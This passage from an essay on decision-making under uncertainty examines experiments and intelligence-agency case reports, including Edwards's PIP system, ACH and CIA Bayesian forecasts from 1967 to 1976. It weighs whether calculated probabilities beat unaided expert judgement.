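COVID-19 provides examples of both, depending on the question. King calls the pandemic a classic case of radical uncertainty, and Kay says it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Yet before it happened, they wrote in their book that readers should expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, a rough forecast about a broader class of events. Karnofsky thinks the pandemic shows explicit probabilities at their best. In February 2021 he estimated that meeting two friends indoors carried a 1 in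 2,000 chance of infection, and calculated that the expected harm equalled losing about an hour of life.

But a range can be too wide to help. *EAs Should Use Less Bayesian Reasoning*, a 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, argues that updating will not correct an arbitrary prior. Correcting a prior of 10% when the right figure is one in ten million takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about a million to one. Other forum members replied that people who know little should start with a wide prior or a range, and one suggested a range from one in a million to 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would change that to one in 100,000 to 91%. The same commenter acknowledged that updating may not narrow such a range, and suggested looking for actions that do well across it. Another commenter doubted that even the usual candidates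 for such actions, such as keeping options open, are reliably good.

The objection from radical uncertainty therefore succeeds against a single posterior calculated from an incomplete list, and nobody can give a probability to a possibility that they cannot describe. But the manager can describe success, so she can still give it a probability. Her range of 35% to 68% is entirely above the 30% threshold, so she can launch. If the launch cost $5 million, the threshold would be 50%, which is inside her range, so she could not decide from the range alone. She might then run a smaller trial or look for reasons for failure that she has missed.

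Kay and King might not object to this use of numbers. A reviewer in Law & Liberty notes that they criticise retirement calculators for requiring exact figures for unknowns such as the user's lifespan, but presumes they would accept a range of values. Their advice to avoid numbers is most persuasive where an honest range would include every threshold that matters, as it might for the price of copper in twenty years. A mining company would then do better to make a plan that works at both high and low prices, perhaps using scenario planning, than to calculate a posterior.

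## Experiments comparing calculated probabilities with unaided judgement

A manager who has listed the main possibilities and put rough numbers on the evidence can either calculate a posterior or judge it unaided. The second step in the argument for formal updating is that calculation is more accurate, since otherwise it would not be worth the effort. In the 1960s Edwards designed the first full system for organisations to calculate posteriors from experts' judgements, and compared it with three methods in which people did the whole task themselves.

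### People judge, a computer multiplies

Edwards called his design a *probabilistic information processing* system, or PIP. He believed that people revise their opinions too little when they combine many pieces of evidence, but that experts can judge how strongly a single report favours one hypothesis over another. In a PIP, staff first discard irrelevant reports. Experts then judge a likelihood ratio for each remaining report, and a computer multiplies the ratios into running odds. A commander watches the odds and can overrule them if they are absurd. People must supply the hypotheses and possible actions, because the computer cannot generate them.

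The experts judge likelihood ratios because judging the individual probabilities proved impossible. When six of the experimenters tried to estimate how probable each report would be under each hypothesis, irrelevant details determined their answers. For example, a report that the cake at a diplomatic reception had candied flowers is more probable than a report that it had candied edelweiss, whether or not war is coming. The extra detail lowers the probability under both hypotheses in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

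### A simulated crisis

The main experiment was set in an imaginary 1975 with six great powers. After about ten hours of lessons on this world and a difficult exam, 34 students worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites. In one report, agents inferred from the output of parachute factories and military boot shops that the Soviet Union had expanded its paratroop units by about 20%. Most reports meant very little. After every report, the students compared each of five possible wars with continued peace, starting from odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace.

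The students worked alone, in four groups that answered different questions:

| Group | What each student judged after a report | Who combined the reports | Slope against PIP | Typical odds of war when PIP's were 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Likelihood ratio of that report | Computer | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Odds | Odds of war, given all reports so far | Student | 0.422 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Probability | Probability of war, given all reports so far | Student | 0.388 | 4.6 to 1 |
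| Insurance | Fair price for a policy that pays 100 if war breaks out | Student | 0.273 | 1.9 to 1 |

The slope compares the groups' final odds on a logarithmic scale. Where PIP's odds were ten times higher in one case than in another, the odds group's were only 10^0.422, or 2.6, times higher. Dividing 1 by each slope shows that PIP was 2.4 times as responsive as the odds group, 2.6 times as responsive as the probability group and 3.7 times as responsive as the insurance group. These results support Edwards's claim that PIP was at least twice as efficient as the next best system. He designed the insurance group to resemble existing practice, and the result for that group supports the fourfold advantage he gives in his abstract rather than the fivefold one in his introduction.

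Commanders in 1966 probably did not make decisions by pricing hypothetical insurance. The fair price is the probability of war multiplied by 100, so the insurance and probability groups were asked the same question in different words. But when PIP's odds were 99 to 1, the two groups' typical odds differed by a factor of more than two. Some of PIP's fourfold advantage therefore comes from the insurance question being awkward.

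The larger problem is that the experiment had no correct answer. The experimenters had written the reports by intuition, so nobody could calculate how probable war really was. "Efficient" means only that the odds moved further. Edwards defended this measure because all four groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between PIP's final odds and the others'. He argued that the best system was therefore the one that reached the shared conclusion from the least information. But a group that exaggerated every report would also score well on this measure. Raising the odds group's combined likelihood ratios to the power of 2.4 would have made that group as responsive as PIP, without anyone judging a likelihood ratio.

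On average, a student in the PIP group gave about 105 likelihood ratios stronger than 2 to 1 in 5,400 judgements. The changes that students in the other groups made to their answers implied only 10 to 16 such ratios. So the groups' results differed partly because students who had to consider each report separately found more evidence in it, and not only because PIP multiplied correctly.

They lost some of this sensitivity when they could see the result. In a follow-up, 11 of the same students judged likelihood ratios, and six of them could also see the running odds. Where the odds from the students without the display were ten times higher, the odds from those with it were only about 4.4 times higher. Edwards suspected that the students who saw the running odds were adjusting their ratios to get the total they wanted. He recommended hiding the running odds from the experts, though he expected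 this to be hard to enforce in a real organisation.

### Student editors and pairs of letters

Edwards's report also includes a smaller experiment, which Lawrence Phillips ran for his doctorate, that did have a correct answer. The participants were six editors of the student newspaper at the University of Michigan. A computer had counted how often various pairs of letters began and ended words in each man's editorials. The pair "th", for example, was about 12 times as common at the beginning of a word as at the end. The editors, who did not see the counts, estimated this ratio for 30 pairs. They also saw sets of ten pairs, drawn from either the beginnings or the ends of words, and judged the odds that each set came from the beginnings.

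The editors' own odds were far too cautious. Their typical odds were about a twentieth of the correct figure for pairs from the beginnings of words, and wrong by a factor of more than a thousand for pairs from the ends. The editors mostly looked for "th" and "he" and treated the other pairs as nearly worthless.

Multiplying the editors' estimated ratios did not reliably fix this. One set of calculated odds favoured the wrong source, and another was more extreme than the correct odds. Most of the editors overestimated how often pairs came at the beginning of words, and multiplication compounds this error. When the true ratio was 1, one editor's typical estimate was 1.32. The error is small for one pair, but over ten pairs it multiplies the odds by 1.32¹⁰, or about 16.

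After Phillips removed this bias, the calculated odds fell between the editors' own odds and the correct ones. He could remove it only because he knew the true ratios. An organisation would have to estimate its experts' biases from past cases with known outcomes, and if it has many such cases, it may not need the experts' ratios at all.

### When people learn the outcomes

Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965), in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, gave people much more practice. At Ohio State University, four trained students worked through 30 four-hour sessions in which they had to infer which of eight strategies was behind an imaginary enemy's military build-ups. Each build-up was described by 25 features, such as the number of air squadrons. At the start of each session, the students learned which strategies had been behind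 the previous session's build-ups. They judged how probable each strategy was and estimated how often each feature occurred with each strategy. A computer used the frequency estimates to calculate posterior probabilities.

The calculated posteriors were better until about the fifteenth session, when the students caught up. Over the whole experiment, the students and the computer did not differ significantly in the average probability they gave to the correct strategy. But the computer ranked the correct strategy first more often, in 54% of cases against the students' 47%. A program that learned the relationships from past outcomes, without the students' estimates, also ranked it first in 54% of cases.

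Two of the students accounted for most of the computer's advantage. After 28 sessions, both were still ignoring at least eight of the 25 features. The most successful student used as many as 23 features and beat the computer. In the studies of the editors and the simulated crisis, people who judged everything at once also overlooked weak evidence. A formula is useful partly because it includes every feature each time.

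In a second experiment, Schum and colleagues blurred the reconnaissance data, expecting the students to fall further behind the computer as the data got worse. Instead, the students gave the correct strategy higher average probabilities than the computer did, and the two ranked it first about equally often. The higher probabilities are not good evidence of better judgement, because scoring by average probability, like the plain-distance penalty in the accuracy argument, rewards claims of certainty. Schum and colleagues acknowledged that the students had nothing to lose by exaggerating.

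These results weaken the case for calculation for experienced staff who regularly learn how their cases turned out. The calculation helped most in the early sessions, so it might be more useful to a new employee, or to a firm that has just installed an unfamiliar fraud screen.

### Reports that share a source

The most serious failure of a PIP is to treat dependent evidence as independent. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 10%, and three reports of troop movements each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent given each hypothesis, the posterior odds are

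(1 to 9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 9

which is a probability of 88%. If all three reports copy the same source, they amount to one report. The odds are then 4 to 9, and the probability is 31%.

Even a small chance of copying matters. Suppose that each source would report troop movements with probability 80% if an attack were coming and 20% if not, which gives the likelihood ratio of 4. Three independent sources would all report movements with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, before an attack and 0.2³, or 0.8%, otherwise. If they were copying one source, the figures would be 80% and 20%. Averaging the two cases according to how likely copying is, and then applying Bayes' rule, gives:

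| Chance that the reports copy one source | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 100% | 31% |

A 10% chance of copying moves the probability a third of the way from 88% to 31%, because three false alarms are very unlikely to coincide by chance but quite likely to occur together if they all come from one source.

Some connections between reports are harmless. Edwards gives the example of the Soviet army cancelling leave while Moscow recalls its diplomats from Washington. The two events tend to occur together because both are preparations for war. If that is their only connection, multiplying their ratios is correct.

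When reports share a source, Edwards proposes that experts judge each new report in light of the earlier ones it depends on. If the second report definitely copies the first, its likelihood ratio is 1. Judging reports this way removes some of the simplicity that made PIP attractive, because experts can no longer consider one report at a time. But they need to see only the earlier reports, not the running odds that distorted people's judgements in the follow-up experiment.

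The early experiments largely avoided the problem of dependent evidence. Edwards wrote his reports to be as unrelated as possible, which the students found unnatural, and Schum and colleagues chose each feature of a build-up separately at random. Their results therefore show how calculation performs when multiplying is legitimate. The CIA later tried Bayesian methods on live questions but, like other intelligence agencies, could not arrange for its evidence to be independent.

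Conservatism also looks more reasonable when reports are dependent. Someone who gives evidence a third of its proper weight (b = 1/3 in the earlier formula) will answer 31% after the three reports, because the cube root of 4 × 4 × 4 is 4. That answer is far too low if the reports are independent, but exactly right if they are copies. People who have learned that news often repeats itself may also discount evidence in laboratory experiments where the reports are independent.

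A computer can account for dependence between facts if someone specifies how they are connected. One way to do this is with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with probabilities attached to each link. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes an online system in which groups reason with such networks, and reports success on short problems that imitate intelligence analysis. The study compared these groups with individuals, so the benefit may come partly from working in a group.

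### Formulas against experts

Psychologists had already been comparing formulas with experts for years, though the formulas usually didn't use Bayes' rule. In *mechanical prediction*, a formula or table combines the facts about a case, so the same facts always produce the same prediction. In *clinical prediction*, an expert combines them by judgement. According to Edwards's report, Paul Meehl found 20 relevant studies for a 1954 book, and in all but one the mechanical predictions were at least as good as the clinical ones.

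*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a later review by Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. It also found mechanical prediction more accurate, by about 10% on average, though the two methods did about equally well in many of the studies. The difference was larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), a review by Kuncel and colleagues, found that mechanical combinations of information about applicants had an average correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' combinations.

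Even a crude formula can predict better than unaided judgement. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) examined formulas that put every fact on a common scale and add them with equal weights, so nobody has to estimate likelihood ratios or work out which fact matters most. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of the applicants' test scores, grades and college quality had a correlation of 0.48 with those later ratings.

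Experts still have a necessary role. Edwards's report describes Jack Sawyer's 1963 analysis of some 40 comparisons, which separated the collection of information from its combination. Sawyer found that mechanical methods were generally better, but suggested that a clinician might be most useful as "a sensitive measuring instrument". For example, an interviewer can rate how clearly an applicant explains a problem, and a formula can combine that rating with the test scores. PIP divides the work between people and a formula in a similar way.

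### A structured technique, and two statistical corrections

Intelligence agencies adopted a different kind of procedure. A US law passed in 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, required analysts to use structured techniques. One of the best known is *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis on a scale from −2 to 2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

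This rule can discard much of the information. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one hypothesis has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, and another has three ratings of 0, one of 1 and one of −1. ACH ranks the second hypothesis higher, although almost nothing supports it. The method also has no step for base rates, so, as Dhami et al. (2019) point out, it will depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others.

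Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. Half of the analysts had just had training in ACH and used it, and the other half worked as they liked. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the correct answers are:

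| Tribe | Base rate | Posterior | Posterior if all base rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

Someone who ignored the base rates would thus think that the man most probably came from the rarest tribe.

The analysts who used ACH were better at telling which characteristics were informative, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent than those of the analysts who worked as they liked. Both groups did poorly. Correcting the probabilities afterwards and then averaging them across analysts together reduced the average error by 61%.

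The correction makes each analyst's probabilities coherent. Many people give the four tribes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and the simplest remedy is to divide each figure by the total. These two invented analysts show how correcting and averaging work together:

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo | Total | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 20% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 160% | 15 |
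| First, corrected | 13% | 19% | 38% | 31% | 100% | 4 |
| Second analyst | 5% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 115% | 8 |
| Second, corrected | 4% | 9% | 61% | 26% | 100% | 7 |
| Average of corrected figures | 8% | 14% | 49% | 29% | 100% | 2 |

The average does so well here because one analyst puts Conda too low and the other too high. If both had made the same mistake, averaging would have preserved it. An organisation therefore gains more from analysts who worked independently than from a committee whose members have already persuaded one another.

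A correction can also make probabilities more extreme. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier study of intelligence analysts whose real forecasts had been too cautious, and much of this error disappeared when researchers moved the forecasts closer to 0 or 100%. One way to do this is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring them, for example, turns a forecast of 70% into 84% and one of 30% into 16%. The right power depends on the forecasters' past record. Schum and colleagues' students were overconfident, so squaring their odds would have made their judgements worse.

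These results alone do not count against calculating with Bayes' rule, because an analyst with a spreadsheet could have found the correct answer to the tribe problem in a few minutes. But in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with a procedure that splits Bayes' rule into parts, and found that neither made people more accurate or helped them deal with correlated evidence. Correcting and averaging the judgements again produced large gains. So an agency that can collect several independent opinions on a question has better evidence for correcting and averaging them than for teaching its analysts a Bayesian worksheet.

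### Bayes' rule or any consistent method?

Most of the gain in these studies seems to come from combining judgements consistently rather than from Bayes' rule in particular. Equal weights and simple averages also beat unaided experts, and neither requires a likelihood ratio. None of these experiments compared PIP with a plain sum of the same experts' ratings, which would test this directly.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the two to perform similarly. Taking logarithms turns the odds form of Bayes' rule into a sum:

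log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio 1 + log likelihood ratio 2 + …

A points system is therefore a rough version of Bayes' rule. Suppose that 1% of a firm's invoices are fraudulent, and that clerks look for three independent signs. New bank details have a likelihood ratio of 10, a suspiciously round total has one of 5, and a missing order number has one of 4. If each sign is rare enough that its absence means little, counting signs compares with Bayes' rule as follows:

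| Signs present | Count | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Missing order number | 1 | 4% |
| Round total | 1 | 5% |
| New bank details | 1 | 9% |
| Round total and missing order number | 2 | 17% |
| New bank details and missing order number | 2 | 29% |
| New bank details and round total | 2 | 34% |
| All three | 3 | 67% |

Here, counting the signs never ranks a less probable fraud above a more probable one, though it does create ties. It would do so if one sign were far stronger than the others. With likelihood ratios of 100, 2 and 2, an invoice with only the strong sign has a 50% chance of being fraudulent, but it would rank below an invoice with both weak signs, which has a 4% chance.

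If the firm has time to investigate only the 20 most suspicious invoices each week, counting the signs of fraud on each may be enough to rank them. To check every invoice with more than a 20% chance of fraud, it needs probabilities, which it can get without Bayes' rule by recording how often invoices with one, two or three signs turn out to be fraudulent.

Such records, like a table of counts, go out of date when the base rate changes, and Bayes' rule then has a clearer advantage. In the office where one invoice in ten is fraudulent, a missing order number alone implies a 31% chance of fraud, so the clerks should check every invoice with at least one sign. A points system with a cut-off of two signs, which worked fairly well at the first office, would miss many of these frauds.

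## Case reports from intelligence analysis, 1967 to 1976

Edwards could make the reports in his experiments as unrelated as he liked, but CIA analysts had to use whatever arrived from agents, aerial photographs and radio broadcasts. Some of them tried Bayesian methods on real questions from 1967 onwards, and in 1975 Kahneman helped to prepare a related study for Israel's foreign minister. The participants' accounts are mainly relevant to the third step of the argument for formal updating, that people in an organisation can supply good enough inputs.

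### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

In *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967), Zlotnick proposed that CIA analysts judge likelihood ratios and leave the multiplication to a formula, much as in Edwards's design. The agency had tried this on the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The two hypotheses were that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba and that it would not. The starting odds for January 1962 were 10 to 1 against a shipment, because the Soviet Union had never sent such weapons abroad and photographs had not confirmed any of the more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba.

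The evidence of the following months brought the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October, shortly before photographs revealed the missiles. The calculation therefore moved in the right direction, but its result depends heavily on the starting odds. Here is the same evidence with two other starting points:

| January 1962 | Mid-September | Early October |
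|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 against (33%) | 63% | 83% |
| 10 to 1 against (9%) | 25% | 50% |
| 100 to 1 against (1%) | 3% | 9% |

Edwards had expected a large number of reports to outweigh almost any starting odds. Zlotnick found that reports on Cuba were plentiful but covered few subjects. He treated several reports of one event as a single piece of evidence to avoid counting it repeatedly, which left too few pieces to outweigh the starting odds. He suggested that an analyst in this position might report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds.

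Many pieces of evidence were also weak. One report quoted a Cuban, possibly Che Guevara, who described NATO's bases as a belt around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be the buckle. The replay treated this remark as 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, and gave the report a 50% chance of being accurate. To allow for doubtful sources, the formula raised each likelihood ratio to the power of the report's reliability, so the remark counted as 1.5^0.5, or 1.22. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow counted as 0.86. Together, the two pieces raised the odds of missiles by only 6%.

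The people who chose these ratios in 1967 already knew about the missiles, so the replay was not a fair test of forecasting. Zlotnick wanted analysts to repeat such calculations with several sets of inputs and use the results to check, not replace, their conventional conclusions.

By 1970 Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, had found that a likelihood ratio can change as a crisis develops. Suppose a large country moves troops towards a small neighbour. "No invasion" covers two possibilities, that the large country is only applying pressure and that it is leaving its neighbour alone. With invented figures, let the chance of troop movements be 90% before an invasion, 85% during a campaign of pressure and 5% otherwise. The ratio depends on how the analyst divides "no invasion" between the two:

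| If there is no invasion, chance that it is a pressure campaign | P(troop movements, given no invasion) | Likelihood ratio for invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 6.9 |
| 95% | 81% | 1.1 |

Early on, the troop movements would be strong evidence of invasion. After weeks of threats, they would hardly change the odds, because the analyst would already expect them as part of a pressure campaign. An analyst therefore cannot judge each report only once. Reports also lose value as they age. A Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was defensive was weak evidence of Soviet policy some months later, because governments change their minds.

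Zlotnick thought that testing the method on current events would avoid hindsight, but that the agency would need many tests to obtain a few that mattered. Warning systems exist to detect sudden changes, and in most weeks nothing changes.

### Six analysts and a war that did not happen

Fisk reported a live test of this kind in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. On 30 August, six senior analysts from different CIA offices estimated the probability of an attack during September. Their estimates were 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

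The analysts then used two methods side by side. Each week they judged the probability of war directly. For the Bayesian method, they took four further steps:

1. Each analyst listed the events of the past week that had influenced their opinion. The absence of an event, such as a call-up of Soviet reserves, could also count.
2. The organisers merged the lists, removed duplicates and tried to keep only events that were roughly independent of one another.
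3. Each analyst judged how likely it was that each event had really happened, how probable it would be if war was coming, and how probable it would be if not.
4. A modified version of Bayes' rule combined these figures with the analyst's calculated probability from the previous week.

No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability was always lower than the direct estimate, and so closer to the truth. For Analyst B, who had started at 85%, the calculated probability was always higher.

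By Bayes' rule, one quiet month is weak evidence about which method is more accurate. Suppose that one method gives war a probability of 10% and the other gives it 20%. Peace is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times as probable under the first figure as under the second. If one of the two figures must be right, and each is equally likely to be, a month of peace raises the first figure's chance of being right from 50% to 53%. It would take 20 independent quiet months to reach odds of 10 to 1, and a single war would halve those odds. Someone who ignored the evidence and said 0% every week would have been more accurate than all five analysts. Their forecasts also do not count as five separate tests, because they all concerned the same event.

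The probabilities should also have fallen as September passed without an attack. If an attack that month was equally likely to come in any of the four weeks, a first week without one has a likelihood ratio of 3/4. Without any other news, Analyst B's 85% should have dropped to 81% after one quiet week, 74% after two and 59% after three. A calculation includes this effect only if somebody lists the quiet weeks as evidence.

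The analysts may also have had different wars in mind. Fisk variously describes the hypothesis as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, a major attack and a nuclear attack. If the analysts' instructions were equally vague, some of the gap between 20% and 85% may have arisen because they were answering different questions.

Fisk valued the method as an "accounting system" for analysts' reasoning, and did not claim that it forecast better. Before the experiment, analysts would accuse one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because there was no record of which facts each had considered. Afterwards, anyone could see that Analyst B had treated the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while Analyst E had taken it as a strong sign that war would not come. A supervisor could then ask them both about the visit. Analyst E wrote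 that the exercise had exposed participants to lines of analysis of which they were "dimly if at all aware".

These benefits came from listing and rating the evidence, and from the weekly meetings. Discovering the disagreement about Kosygin required no multiplication. Zlotnick had similarly argued that tabulating the evidence would improve an analysis even without calculation. An audit team could gain the same advantage by having each member rate the same list of warning signs before the team discusses a case.

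### The CIA's periodic reports

The agency began to use the method regularly a few years later. Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, recalls that CIA director William Colby suggested it, and that Colby's support "opened many doors—and minds". Heuer headed the division that took over this work. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (Schweitzer, 1976) describes three series of reports, on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, Sino-Soviet hostilities and another Arab-Israeli war.

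The analysts for the Middle East reports used four hypotheses about the next 30 days: Syria would plan an attack on Israel, Israel would plan an attack on an Arab state, Egypt would plan to abandon its disengagement agreement, or none of them would plan major hostilities. Schweitzer conceded that these might overlap and did not cover every possibility, but the calculation treated them as mutually exclusive and complete. Each analyst gave the hypotheses starting probabilities, usually between 70% and 95% for no major hostilities.

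At the start of each period, the analysts submitted any evidence they thought relevant, with its date and source. A coordinator combined the submissions and sent the full list to everyone without saying who had contributed what. By the next day, each analyst, working alone, had judged how probable each item was under each hypothesis. Preparing and printing the charts took about two more days, which made the procedure too slow for a crisis.

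Schweitzer works through one item with only two hypotheses. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. The Israeli finance minister then says on the radio that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges that he would say this with probability 99% if Israel were planning an attack and 80% if it were not. The new probability is

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%

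Such a small change looks harmless, but the method multiplies many of them. Suppose the analyst sees 11 items of equal strength, independent given each hypothesis, and that the 80% could as easily have been 90% or 99%:

| Probability of the item if no attack is planned | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack after one item | After 11 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.24 | 12% | 54% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 11% | 24% |
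| 99% | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |

The analyst has no records from which to choose between 80% and 90%, yet the choice decides whether war looks likely. Schweitzer acknowledged this problem, asking how anyone could tell whether an Israeli minister who planned an attack would be more likely to describe troop movements as "precautionary" or as "defense". Analysts had no collection of ministers' speeches before attacks that they could check. They had better evidence when the CIA used Bayes' rule to identify military units from photographs, because they could study known units to find out how often ten tanks appear with a motorised rifle battalion.

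Schweitzer set four conditions for using the method:

- The possible answers must be mutually exclusive, such as war and no war.
- They must be specific outcomes, not a broad topic such as future relations in the Middle East.
- There must be a fairly rich flow of relevant information, because with few items each one has a large effect.
- The event must give advance signs, and not happen largely by chance.

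Even where a question met these conditions, the analysts could not apply strict Bayesian updating. The hypotheses always concerned the next 30 days, so a report from three months earlier had been evidence about a different period. The office dropped old items and recalculated each time from the analysts' original intuitive probabilities, which the analysts also revised at intervals. Schweitzer presents this as a practical compromise. The final figures therefore depended on how much past evidence the office kept and when the analysts revised their starting estimates, as well as on Bayes' rule.

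None of the feared hostilities broke out during the periods studied. According to Schweitzer, the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' judgements did. That agrees with Edwards's experiments, in which calculation moved opinions further, but forecasters who start with a 70% to 95% chance of peace will usually look good by predicting it. Schweitzer said that nobody could know the method's predictive value until one of the hostile hypotheses came true. When the probability of war rose and then fell, he argued that the forecast was not really wrong, because war could have broken out. That is fair for any single forecast, but an office that excuses all its false alarms this way cannot discover that it raises too many. To find out, it would have to collect all its forecasts of, say, 30% and count how often war followed.

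Readers liked the reports. A chart showed the trend and the range of opinion at a glance, and readers could see the evidence for themselves. Schweitzer thought the reports may have succeeded more because they were brief and informative than because the method was valid.

### Setting the inputs to get a result

Some analysts chose their inputs to reach the answer they wanted. In the example of the finance minister, an analyst who wants the probability of attack to be 20% instead of 12% can lower his estimate of the probability that the minister would say the same thing if no attack were planned from 80% to 44%. Nobody can prove that 80% is right and 44% is wrong. The formula makes the adjustment hard to detect, because the reader of the chart sees only the result of a correct calculation.

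Schweitzer says this was "quite rare". In the early reports, each analyst's name appeared beside the line charting their calculated probabilities, and some analysts who disliked the direction of their line altered their inputs. The office then removed the names from those charts and added a separate chart that showed analysts' hunches on a related question, with their names. This let analysts express strong opinions openly without distorting the calculation. Schweitzer says the change almost entirely solved the problem.

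Anonymity addresses one motive for shading the inputs, the wish not to be publicly associated with a conclusion one doesn't believe. It may do less where people care about the decision itself. A purchasing manager who wants to keep a supplier has the same reason to shade the inputs with or without a name on the chart, and anonymity could make this easier. Schweitzer also counts only the manipulation that the office noticed. In Edwards's follow-up experiment, students who could see the running odds gave weaker likelihood ratios even though they had no stake in the answer, so some of the CIA analysts may have adjusted their inputs without meaning to.

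### Nineteen experts for a foreign minister

In early 1975, while trying to negotiate an agreement between Egypt and Israel, the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, passed on the CIA's warning that failure would have dire consequences. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, doubted this and wanted his own analysis. Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe the study they prepared for him in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*. Zvi Lanir led the foreign ministry's new research centre, which Israel had set up after its intelligence services failed to foresee the war of 1973.

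Full decision analysis would have required the government to put a value on every outcome as well as a probability. Lanir and Kahneman considered that unrealistic, so they gave the minister only the probabilities. They compared the report to the dials in a cockpit, with one dial for each event that might keep a leader awake at night. They asked for conditional probabilities, the kind of figure Bayes' rule needs, but did not use the rule itself.

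With Allon they defined five contingencies. The talks could succeed, or they could fail because Egypt made unreasonable demands about its own affairs, because it made unreasonable demands on behalf of other Arab states, because Israel was rigid, or because the United States gave up without blaming anyone. They also chose 22 critical events, including all-out war with Syria, a change of regime in Jordan and the cancellation of Iranian oil supplies. Each event had to be defined clearly enough for a clairvoyant to say whether it would happen. Fisk's war hypothesis might have failed this test.

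The 19 respondents were intelligence analysts, academics and ministry staff. Graduate students trained in probability interviewed each of them for about three hours. Respondents expressed probabilities by comparing a bet on the event with a bet on a wheel of fortune. The interviewers asked for reasons as well as figures. Only the analysts had access to secret intelligence, but Lanir and Kahneman found no systematic differences between the three groups and could not easily tell hawks from doves by their answers.

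The final report had fewer than 2,000 words. The respondents thought that 12 of the events did not depend on the outcome of the talks, seven depended on whether the talks succeeded, and only three depended on how they failed. The most important finding was that failure would make war more likely.

The ministry's director-general looked at the figure for war with Syria and said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman call this shocking. If such a war killed as many Israelis as the 1973 war, in which more than 2,300 soldiers died, a rise of ten percentage points would mean about 230 more expected deaths.

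The study's design helps explain the director-general's reaction. When the interviewers asked whether the way the talks failed would matter, they defined a substantial difference as one of more than 10 percent. The report also did not put a value on a ten-point rise or on the concessions that might avoid it, so he could not tell which concessions would be worth making. Lanir and Kahneman themselves had always thought the probabilities too close to 50% to take literally, so there was good reason to doubt the exact figures, though not to be indifferent to war.

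Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting". He said he had found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments had surprised him and made him think more deeply. So a surprise could matter even to a reader who ignored the exact numbers. A 2017 review of Michael Lewis's *The Undoing Project* in the London Review of Books quotes Kahneman's later conclusion: "No one ever made a decision because of a number." Two officials' reactions to one report are weak support for such a general claim. Lanir and Kahneman also do not say whether the report affected Israel's conduct of the talks, so the case does not show that the surprises changed a decision either.

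### Judging causes instead of conditional probabilities

When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report some thirty years later, a pattern in the answers shocked them. The experts had said that failed talks would make war more likely, but would not change the chance that the regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia would fall. Yet they would surely have agreed that war would weaken fragile regimes. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the experts had unknowingly judged whether failure would directly cause an event, which is an easier question than how probable the event would be if the talks failed.

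Some invented figures show what the respondents left out. Suppose that the chance of war is 20% if the talks succeed and 30% if they fail, and that a regime has a 30% chance of falling if there is war and a 10% chance otherwise. Then:

P(regime falls | success) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14%

P(regime falls | failure) = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 16%

The probabilities differ even though the talks have no direct effect on the regime, but the difference is only two points, which an expert who thinks in round numbers could easily miss. The pattern is therefore less conclusive than Lanir and Kahneman suggest, although Lanir had already noticed in 1975 how much difficulty the respondents had with conditional probabilities.

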